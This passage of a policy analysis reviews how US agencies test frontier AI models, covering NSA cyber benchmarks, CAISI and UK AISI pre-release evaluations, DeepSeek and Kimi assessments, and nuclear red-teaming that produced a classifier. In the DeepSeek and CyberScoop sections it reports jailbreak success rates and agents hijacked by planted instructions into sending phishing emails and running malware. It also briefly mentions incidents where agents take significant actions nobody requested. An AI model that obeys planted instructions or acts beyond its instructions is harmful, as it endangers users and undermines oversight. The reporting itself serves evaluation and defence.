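The order covers only cyber capabilities, so the institute's role in biological and chemical risks stayed as Lutnick and the Action Plan had described it. The institute could also continue its own cyber tests, because Trump did not give the NSA exclusive rights to them. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that most major developers already had testing agreements with the institute, and describes the order as mostly an extension of that practice to more agencies.

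Three days later, Trump gave the security agencies further work in NSPM-11. It gives the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit their standard testing methods. It also requires them, the Pentagon and the Energy Department to form partnerships with willing companies by the same date to protect advanced AI from theft and attack. The Action Plan had named the institute among the agencies for very similar work, but NSPM-11 leaves it out.

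Outsiders cannot judge how well the agencies carried out section 3. The agencies finalized the framework in August 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The White House had still not published it on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear which models the framework covered. The benchmark is classified by design, so the public might never find out if it failed, for example, because the threshold was so high that no model ever crossed it.

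### Objections to the order

Some critics think the order is too weak. The law firm Jones Walker wrote that the framework has "the shape of oversight" but lacks "the ability to say no". The Congressional Research Service wrote that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

Jones Walker also saw the cut to 30 days as a sign that officials regarded the review mainly as a burden on American companies. Sacks' reaction in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) supports this reading. He calls the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. However, the cut would matter less if the NSA could run its benchmark in a week or two, and nobody outside the government knows how long it takes.

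Other critics worry that the scheme will not stay voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, wrote on X that developers "can decline the program" but "can't decline the label", because the NSA applies it using a secret test. Formally, the label has no consequences for a company that refuses to cooperate, and section 3 rules out a licensing requirement. But the Wilson Center reports that in the same month the administration used a temporary export control to limit foreigners' access to an Anthropic model. A developer that remembers this may not feel free to refuse a request. Conner's title refers to a "de facto" licensing system.

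The Federation of American Scientists makes the most careful case against the secrecy in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The Treasury and CISA also help build the benchmark, but both are part of the government. The Federation wants federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory to assess models independently. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would give NIST a definite job under the order.

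The order contains no such criteria. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the order also doesn't limit how long the partners' early access may last, so a powerful model could stay indefinitely with the government and a few favored companies. The developer would have to agree, as the article acknowledges, but a leading developer might well like the arrangement.

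CSIS questioned the choice of agencies because the Treasury leads the clearinghouse, while departments with more cyber expertise only advise it. This objection is weaker for model testing, which the NSA and CISA lead together. The institute's omission there is odd, because it already had working agreements with the developers.

### The four documents compared

| | 2024 memorandum | June 2025 statement | Action Plan | Executive Order 14409 |
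|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead contact | Institute, for voluntary testing before and after release | Institute, for testing and joint research | No general contact; institute leads frontier evaluations | No single contact; Treasury, NSA and CISA design the framework |
| Domains | Cyber, biological, chemical, autonomy; Energy has nuclear and radiological | "Demonstrable risks, such as" cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber and CBRNE | Cyber only |
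| Classified work | NSA for cyber, Energy for nuclear; several agencies for chemical and biological | Institute leads unclassified evaluations and coordinates with security agencies | No explicit assignment of classified model tests | Treasury, NSA and CISA build a classified benchmark |
| Reporting | Annual reports to the President; agencies share results with the institute | None | Institute publishes evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate" | Agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
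| Foreign models | No separate task for the institute | Institute assesses capabilities, adoption, backdoors and influence | Same, plus censorship and state messaging | Not mentioned |
| Societal harms | Privacy, free expression and civil rights, where appropriate | Not mentioned | NIST removes misinformation and diversity from its risk framework | Not mentioned |

### Did the national-security core survive?

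The evidence for continuity in 2025 is good. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the new center as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission". The center still tested whether commercial models could help with hacking, pathogens and chemical weapons, and still relied on voluntary agreements. On a Lawfare podcast about Biden's memorandum, the law professor Aram Gavoor had predicted that much of the policy would survive and that its civil-rights parts would be among the most contested, and the bottom row of the table supports his prediction.

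Carvao took the opposite view in July 2025, seeing the new name as a move away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" and toward speed and competitiveness. Accountability did suffer, since neither Lutnick nor the Action Plan called for anything like the annual reports to the President. His point about risk is weaker, because the Action Plan has the institute evaluate models for risks involving every kind of CBRNE weapon and help with research on controlling AI systems, which partly makes up for dropping AI autonomy as a named subject.

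The larger change came in June 2026, when, within four days, Trump put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models' hacking abilities are dangerous enough to need special handling and canceled the only presidential directive that had made the institute the main contact for developers. The institute's practical influence may have fallen less than these decisions suggest. Tech Policy Press described the civilian side as "sidelined" in May 2026, but also mentioned reports that the institute was forming an interagency group for classified evaluations.

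The claim that the core survived is therefore accurate for the subjects the institute tested, and the institute kept its leading role in biology and chemistry. It also continued to run cybersecurity tests, but in that field it could no longer claim to be the government's main evaluator of commercial models before release.

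## Getting access to models and testing them without classified information

Because developers take part voluntarily, the institute's unclassified testing starts with negotiating an agreement with a developer. The institute then receives a model, chooses and runs tests, and tells the developer what it found, ideally before the model's release. It has published results from this full process for only two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both in late 2024. Its public reports since then have covered Chinese models, with American models included for comparison.

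### Signing an agreement

On 29 August 2024, NIST announced memoranda of understanding that gave the institute early access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). In return, the institute planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

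The texts do not appear to be public, but NIST summarized the usual terms in its March 2026 slides. Besides early access, the institute gets a waiver of the company's terms of service so that its staff can "jailbreak" a model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards). The institute shares its results with the company confidentially. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to hand over unreleased models, but it leaves outsiders knowing much less.

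The institute gets private benchmarks through separate agreements with research organizations such as METR, RAND and SecureBio. Private benchmarks are valuable because the questions in a public one may have been in a model's training data.

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The institute had also renegotiated its agreements with earlier partners, which Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identifies as Anthropic and OpenAI. It is not publicly known which terms changed. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. Meta was not among the five developers, so Tom's Hardware's conclusion that every major American frontier developer now took part is slightly overstated.

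### The notice that disappeared

Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed the announcement. In the Reuters story *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, Rozen (2026) reported that on 11 May the link led to an error page and later to the institute's website. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to her questions. The announcement was still missing in June, when a copy of NIST's list of news from the institute started with an evaluation published on 1 May.

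The reason for the removal is unknown. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* mentions it while describing a fight over AI policy between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and pro-industry officials. The timing is consistent with a connection, since Trump gave the NSA a leading role in cyber testing three weeks later, but no official has publicly confirmed one.

Deleting the notice did not by itself cancel the agreements it described, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) had already reported. No company is publicly known to have withdrawn. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reported, citing two sources, that the institute was still testing frontier models. In the same month, the institute and UK AISI published results from testing American closed models with their safeguards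 switched off, which normally requires the developer's help.

### Receiving the model

According to NIST's May 2026 notice, developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers want these versions because a refusal shows little about what a model can do. If a model declines to explain how to break into a server, it may be unable to, or the answer may have been blocked by a safeguard that a determined attacker could get around.

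To measure how well the safeguards work, testers need a version of the model that has them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes evaluated several versions of the company's "Constitutional Classifiers", a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

The version that testers receive may also differ from the one released to the public. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported testing an early version of o1 that did not have all of its planned safeguards and had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers wrote extra software to help it recover from errors, but warned that a version better at using tools might score higher. OpenAI's own safety report also refers to tests of "a version of" o1, and it omits the results.

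### Choosing and running the tests

In late 2024, the institute tested models mainly by asking them questions with known answers, giving them tasks to complete with software tools, having scientists watch the models work, and trying to jailbreak them. The task-based tests are the most informative about hacking ability, because a model can describe an attack correctly without being able to carry it out.

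In these tests, the model works as an "agent" in an isolated virtual computer. The testers' software sends it a description of the task and the tools available. The model replies with a command, the software runs the command and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes or reaches the step limit.

The institute tested hacking ability with Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional competitions. In each challenge, the model must find and exploit a weakness to obtain hidden text called a flag. In the o1 test, every model had ten attempts per challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The main score is the share of challenges that a model solved at least once, which is a reasonable measure because a real attacker can also try repeatedly.

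To test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI staff first ran a practice set of tasks and checked the results for technical problems that might have held the model back. They then adjusted the prompts and the test environment, ran the full set, reviewed the results and wrote a report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). With o1, problems remained after the full run, so they made more fixes and ran everything again.

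Such repairs take up limited access time, but without them the testers could mistake a software fault for a model's lack of ability. The testers also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so their results may understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

### Telling the developer

The two institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic and OpenAI before each model's release, but that feedback is not public. The feedback was not a license to release the models, and both technical reports warn against treating the results as a sign that a model is safe or suitable for release.

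The companies have described some of the later feedback. Anthropic said it used findings from the tests of its classifiers to strengthen them. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's work with the institute uncovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the company's agents. An attacker could have used them to control the computer an agent was using and impersonate its user on websites. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were "useless", until researchers combined them with a known way of hijacking agents.

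### What the tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 found

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarize the results. In the table, "best comparison" is the highest score among the testers' reference models.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hacking challenges (institute) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
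| Improving AI models (institute) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Each of the 40 challenges is worth 2.5 percentage points, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only one challenge behind the best comparison model. The lead for o1 is more meaningful because it solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did.

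Scores also depend on how the testers set up a test. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 57% at improving AI models when the institute evaluated it. It was also one of the comparison models in the evaluation of o1, where the best comparison model scored only 49% at the same task. If the institute included Sonnet in the comparison for that task, its score fell by at least eight points within weeks.

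NIST's summary and the technical report give different scores for o1 in UK AISI's hacking tests. On tasks for a "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 scored 36% and the best comparison model scored 46% according to the summary, but both scored 46% according to the technical report. The summary is probably wrong, because 36% was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on these tasks in the previous month's notice, and NIST reused some of that notice's wording.

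In biology, the institute used multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly scored well below human experts, but with access to bioinformatics software it did better than them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 performed about as well as the best comparison models, and it also improved with tools. The questions are about ordinary laboratory research, so the results don't directly show whether either model could help someone make a weapon.

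The institute also tried publicly available jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most worked. NIST noted that this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. The published o1 evaluation does not include an equivalent test.

### Did the institute test two unreleased models?

Under the 2024 memorandum, the institute was to "pursue" tests of at least two unreleased frontier models by 22 April 2025. It appears to have met this target, since it published two such tests before the end of 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* and OpenAI's safety report confirm that the tests took place.

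Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so the pre-release test was over before the assignment existed. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, 42 days after the signing and well before the deadline. The o1 test is therefore the only one in the public record that clearly falls within the period.

The institute may have tested other models in those months without publishing the results. The Claude Opus 4 tests do not show whether it did, because Anthropic released that model in May 2025, a month after the deadline, and the work Anthropic described was on safeguards.

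The memorandum also listed the dangers that the tests had to cover:

| Required subject | Published tests of the two models |
|---|---|
| Offensive cyber operations | Covered for both |
| Biological weapons | General research questions for both, none specific to weapons |
| Chemical weapons | None |
| Malicious behavior without human direction | Partly covered, through hacking tasks that the model carried out itself |
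| Automating the development of dangerous models | Partly covered, through tasks on improving ordinary AI models |

Biden wrote "biological or chemical", so a biology test alone may satisfy the text. Chemistry is still the clearest gap in the published testing. NIST's March 2026 slides list chemical capabilities among the subjects the institute assesses, so officials have probably done chemical tests that they have not published.

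In October 2026, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported on DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with the institute. Its 600 questions cover subjects such as designing molecules and synthesizing chemicals, and the answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best model scored about 67%. The models answered most of the questions that they had classified as potentially dangerous. The benchmark fills a gap, but it came almost a year and a half after the deadline.

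The institute met the literal requirement to pursue tests, since it had working agreements with two developers. A stricter reading would require two tests completed after the signing, and the public record shows only one. This shortfall seems minor, since the institute had already shown it could do the work by testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A more important gap is that the published test results contain little about weapons. It is not publicly known whether the national security adviser received the findings, as Biden also required.

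### Evaluations of Chinese models

Chinese models are easier to obtain because many of them are open-weight. The institute can test them without an agreement, but usually only after their public release.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from 30 September 2025, covers three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were larger:

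- **Hijacking:** Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.
- **Jailbreaks:** With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. The figure for the American models was 8%.
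- **Propaganda:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick used the results to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department's obvious interest in this conclusion is a reason to examine the methods closely, but it does not make the measurements wrong.

In April 2026 the institute tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May, reported that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models. According to DeepSeek's own figures, it matched American models that were only about two months old.

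To get a single figure for each model, the institute treated the models like students taking an exam. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. The institute estimated abilities and difficulties together from the test results, giving each of the five subjects equal weight. It then converted the abilities to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

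DeepSeek's model scored 96% or 97% on all three mathematics tests, but only 32% on the institute's own hacking benchmark, against 71% for GPT-5.5, and 44% on a private software test, against 78%. DeepSeek could not have prepared its model for a private test, and the institute chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. These are good reasons to trust the institute's estimate more than DeepSeek's, although the institute calculated the hacking score from only some of the tasks.

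This report covers only one of the dangers Lutnick had named, hacking. NIST's 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, goes somewhat further, finding that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models did. It also explains that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however strong they are.

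The institute then worked with UK AISI to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The two institutes published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, so people who planned to download the model had advance warning.

In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never ran arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. NIST concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulated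 network had no active defenders, so attacking a real company would be harder.

### More than 40 evaluations

NIST announced in May 2026 that the institute had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. By then, it had published at least five reports on particular models, covering Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, the three DeepSeek models of September 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot's model was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025.

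The five published reports represent about one in eight of the more than 40 evaluations. The share may be even smaller, because "such" refers to evaluations under agreements with developers, and the institute had no known agreement with DeepSeek or Moonshot. On that reading, only the two reports from 2024 count.

The institute's figure of 40 evaluations combines tests before and after models' release, and NIST did not explain what counts as one evaluation. Tests of five versions of a safeguard on one model could count as one evaluation or five. The institute used results for 35 models in a single graph of American and Chinese progress in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the 40 could plausibly include relatively few tests of unreleased models.

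The claim is therefore believable, but outsiders cannot use it to judge whether the institute tests important models in time. A list of models with their testing and release dates would let them judge this without revealing any results. Such a list became less likely in June 2026, when the institute was ordered to stop publishing its findings, according to reports cited in a letter by Senator Ted Budd (2026).

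### The guidance for developers

The institute published a first draft of its guidance on misuse risks in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, before the memorandum's 22 April deadline, but no final version is publicly known.

The March 2026 slides list three newer documents from the same series: NIST AI 800-2 on automated evaluations, 800-3 on statistical methods and 800-4 on monitoring models after release. The slides omit the guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, which NIST's website still listed only as a draft in August 2026.

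The institute therefore did most of this assignment but did not finish it. Developers can still use the drafts, since following NIST guidelines is voluntary. However, a draft is a weaker basis for a contract or a company policy, because NIST may change it. NIST has not publicly explained the delay. The most likely reason is that the new leadership had other priorities. The guidelines planned in March 2026 included one to help developers prevent "distillation", in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of a developer's model.

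The institute had the same deadline to develop or recommend benchmarks for general abilities. It used public benchmarks in its 2024 tests and later built its own, but it is not publicly known to have formally recommended any before the deadline.

### How this kind of testing fails

The institute can receive a model too late for its findings to help the developer fix it before release, although a late test may still help officials understand a crisis. According to Transformer, the institute seems to have tested an Anthropic model only days before the company took it offline in June 2026, after the government had restricted exports of the company's Mythos and Fable models. The institute may also have tested the model earlier without saying so.

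**Short tests.** Both 2024 reports describe a "limited period" of access, without giving its length, and warn that users will probably find ways to get more out of the models than the testers did. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a June 2024 forum post about the original version of that model, makes a similar argument about UK AISI, which had tested the model before release. The post infers from Anthropic's description that UK AISI had only shallow access. Testers with shallow access might miss a dangerous ability that users, with much more time and better techniques, would eventually find, so a short test that finds no danger is weaker evidence than one that does.

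A developer can decline to provide a model, provide a version other than the one testers need, or ignore their advice. No company with an agreement is publicly known to have refused a request, but the institute does not publish its requests, so a refusal could easily stay secret. Transformer noted that the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the institute. This could mean that the institute had less access or found less, but its results are confidential by default, so the companies may have left them out.

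## Testing with classified information at the NSA, Energy and Homeland Security

In the 2024 memorandum, Biden assigned the tests that need classified information to agencies that already hold it: the NSA for hacking, the Department of Energy for nuclear and radiological risks, and several agencies together for chemical and biological weapons. The Department of Energy's nuclear work is the easiest to trace, mostly because Anthropic, whose models the department tested, wrote about it.

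### Why some tests have to be secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects "restricted data", which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of material for them. The government usually treats such information as secret from the moment it exists, even if someone worked it out without seeing a secret document. A chatbot could therefore produce restricted data by giving a correct, unpublished answer about weapon design. Biden seems to have had this in mind, because he told Energy to advise him every year whether its test results required action to prevent the disclosure of restricted data.

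Other tests depend on secret information about threats. An intelligence agency might know, for example, where a terrorist group got stuck trying to make a weapon. The most useful test would be whether a model would get the group past that obstacle, but the test question would reveal what the agency knows and perhaps how it found out. Similarly, a realistic hacking test might use software flaws that the NSA knows about but the manufacturer doesn't.

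Results can be sensitive too, because a ranking of models by how well they attack power grids would show attackers which one to use. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says hacking benchmarks could similarly help malicious actors evaluate or improve their own systems. It adds that secrecy makes it hard for customers, researchers and smaller developers to tell whether officials apply the rules consistently. Developers also can't fix a weakness that nobody is allowed to describe to them.

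### The NSA's cyber tests

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023. Biden gave the center until 21 February 2025 to prepare its rapid cyber tests. The tests had to assess how much a misused model could speed up an offensive operation. This is harder to measure than success at hacking challenges, because an operation also involves choosing targets and staying hidden, and testers need to know how fast skilled hackers work without the model. The NSA employs such hackers, so it is well placed to make the comparison.

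To do what Biden asked, the NSA would have needed a standard set of tests it could run on a new model within days or weeks. It is not publicly known whether the NSA had such tests by the deadline, or which models it has tested since.

Trump's instruction in Executive Order 14409 to "develop and maintain" a classified cyber benchmark weakly suggests that the NSA did not already have a finished one. But the order also called for a threshold and involved the Treasury and CISA, so officials may have wanted to extend existing tests. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

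The White House said it had completed the order's voluntary framework on time. As of mid-August, according to Campus Technology, it had not said when testing would begin. The framework is an arrangement with companies, so it could be finished without a working benchmark, which is a set of technical tests.

In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Kosiba, told reporters that many conversations were under way with frontier model companies. He did not name the companies or the models that the NSA uses, or disclose whether anyone had given it an unreleased system (Defense One, 2026). According to the article, "access" could mean using a company's online service, installing a model in a government environment, or testing the security of classified networks. An ordinary online service would be unsuitable for classified tests because the NSA would have to send secret questions to the company's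 computers.

There is more public evidence of the NSA using advanced models than of it testing them. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) describes Anthropic engineers helping NSA officials build applications with Mythos, though it was unclear whether the agency had used the model in live operations. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, has a task force on putting commercial models on the most secret Pentagon and NSA networks. The task force gets its technical expertise mainly from the AI Security Center, according to a Politico report summarized by The Decoder.

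This work could help with testing, because a model that already runs on a secret network is much easier to test there. Officials who use a model every day also learn what it can do. However, their experience doesn't produce scores for comparing models, and the task force may take up the time of the experts who would run the tests.

The framework reportedly excludes open models. The NSA can still test them, since it can download them without anyone's permission. But if the exclusion also applies to the "covered frontier model" label, an open model could be as good at hacking as a covered one and not get the same special handling.

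In a letter of 3 August 2026, five Democratic senators asked which agencies would decide that a model is a security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The unclassified answer could describe who runs the tests without revealing the tests themselves.

The AI Security Center has survived as the Super Intelligence Security Center, although Trump dismissed the NSA's director, Timothy Haugh, in April 2025. On 16 October 2026, it joined the institute and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want developers to share information about these incidents with both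 the institute and the NSA center. The two offices evidently work together on unclassified guidance, which makes cooperation on secret tests more plausible but doesn't show that it happens.

### Energy's nuclear tests

The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, six months before Biden's memorandum ordered such testing. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the pilot program would run until February 2025 and include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

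Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios there was "a national security imperative" in testing whether AI could produce nuclear or radiological risks. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, but it planned to share some with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could do their own testing.

The memorandum's instructions to Energy were unusually detailed, so it is possible to compare them with what Axios and Anthropic have published about the Claude tests:

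| Required of Energy | Published information on the Claude tests |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure for classified tests | Testers used a top secret environment |
| A way for people to red-team models | NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models for a year |
| Secure transfer of companies' models | Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through Amazon Web Services |
| Automated tests with regular updates | None |
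| Initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model | None |
| Tests without significant modifications | Probably done, but not stated |
| Tests with modifications that improve performance, where appropriate | None |

The Energy Department repeatedly tested at least one company's models in a secure environment. It is less clear whether the department could do this as quickly or as thoroughly as Biden wanted.

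The year of red-teaming is consistent with the 30-day limit, which applied only to the "initial" evaluation of a model. The 30 days also started only when the NNSA received the model "at an appropriate classification level", so the time needed to get it into a secure facility did not count. Energy could therefore have started testing months after a company offered a model and still met the limit.

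Tests of modified models matter because someone who steals a model, or downloads an open one, can train it further. This could remove its refusals of dangerous requests or add specialized knowledge, so a test of the original model might underestimate the danger. To test a modified version of a closed model like Claude, the NNSA would need either the model's internal parameters or Anthropic's help.

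Both of the Claude models that Axios names were public by the summer of 2024, so most of the pilot took place after their release. Anthropic therefore could not use the later findings to fix those models before release. The memorandum allowed this timing because it required the institute, but not Energy, to seek models before release.

### A classifier built from secret knowledge

The tests led to at least one practical result. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the NNSA and Energy's national laboratories on a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories. It is meant to flag conversations that suggest someone is trying to develop a nuclear weapon, but not harmless ones about power plants, medicine or policy.

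The main difficulty was that the NNSA could not show Anthropic its secrets and Anthropic could not show the NNSA its users' conversations. They solved it in several steps:

1. The NNSA used its red-teaming to write a list of warning signs at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless, based on examples from the NNSA.
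4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.
5. Anthropic made improvements, and they repeated the process.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These numbers also reveal what the test set looked like. Missed warnings were the only errors, and they made up 5.2% of the worrying prompts but 3.8% of all prompts. The share of worrying prompts was therefore

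0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73,

or nearly three quarters. Real conversations are very different, because hardly any of them are about building nuclear weapons. False alarms matter far more in that setting, and the test had relatively few harmless prompts with which to measure them. If there were 80, for example, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 3% or 4%. That would be tens of thousands of mistakes in a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

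The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East led many people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well in practice but did not publish error rates for real conversations, so outsiders cannot fully verify this.

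The classifier, which Biden had not asked for, is the best public evidence that the nuclear tests were useful. It shows that an agency can turn secret findings into a tool that engineers without access to those secrets can use. Anthropic planned to share the method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA.

### Politics and disruption at Energy

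In February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over safeguards threatened the partnership. Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The Energy Department then said it was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses" of Anthropic's technology, according to Salem in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*.

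It is unclear whether the NNSA stopped testing Claude. The tests are meant to find out whether members of the public could misuse the model, which matters even if no federal employee uses it, but a strict official could still count a test as a "use". The NSA's reported work with Mythos a few months later suggests that agencies did not apply the ban uniformly.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, directs national-security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The text published by the White House allows exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", so some testing with these companies could continue.

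The NNSA also had staffing problems. In February 2025, about a week before the deadline for the NNSA's testing capability, the Energy Department dismissed several hundred of the agency's employees, then reversed most of the dismissals within days. During the government shutdown that October, the department put about 1,400 NNSA employees on unpaid leave. The effect on the small group that tests AI models is unclear, but a test that has to finish in 30 days is vulnerable to such interruptions.

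In mid-2026 the NNSA authorized its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data, which it developed with Amazon Web Services, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The NNSA announced the system for the Genesis Mission, Trump's program for using AI in science, and did not mention testing commercial models for dangers, though the system could probably support such tests. The announcement suggests that the NNSA had no cloud system with the same authorization during its earlier work on Claude. The testers may have relied on their own knowledge of weapons and kept restricted data off the system they used.

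The Mjölnir AI Testbed, another Energy project, is separate from the nuclear testing. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed it with the department's cybersecurity office, and it lets electricity companies and others upload models and attack them. According to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*, the testbed measures how easily someone can manipulate a model or make it leak data. It does not test whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

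### The plan for chemical and biological tests

The departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the institute had until 22 May 2025 to give the national security adviser a roadmap for classified chemical and biological testing of AI models. They had to consider which tests to do first and on what scale, how to keep others from mistaking the tests for weapons development, how to protect secret information, and how to sustain the testing.

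Energy's pilot project was due only 60 days later. Hardly anyone could build a secure laboratory in that time, so Energy would probably have had to use one of the national laboratories that already do classified work. It would also have had to start before the roadmap was finished.

The pilot project was easy to complete under a literal reading of the memorandum, because Energy had to provide expertise and facilities "capable of conducting classified tests" but did not have to conduct a test. Better evidence of success would be a completed test of at least one advanced model, with Homeland Security's threat experts explaining what the result meant. Likely signs of failure would be a roadmap without funding, a facility without cleared biologists, or agencies that each ran their own tests without comparing the results.

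It is unclear whether the agencies delivered the roadmap or the pilot project. Biden did not require them to publish either, and both were due while the new administration was still writing its own AI policy. The Action Plan, released two days after the pilot project was due, called for tests covering chemical and biological risks but did not explicitly assign classified tests to any agency. NSPM-11 does not publicly assign them either, though its classified annex could. Since June 2026, there has been no public presidential instruction to carry out the plan for classified testing.

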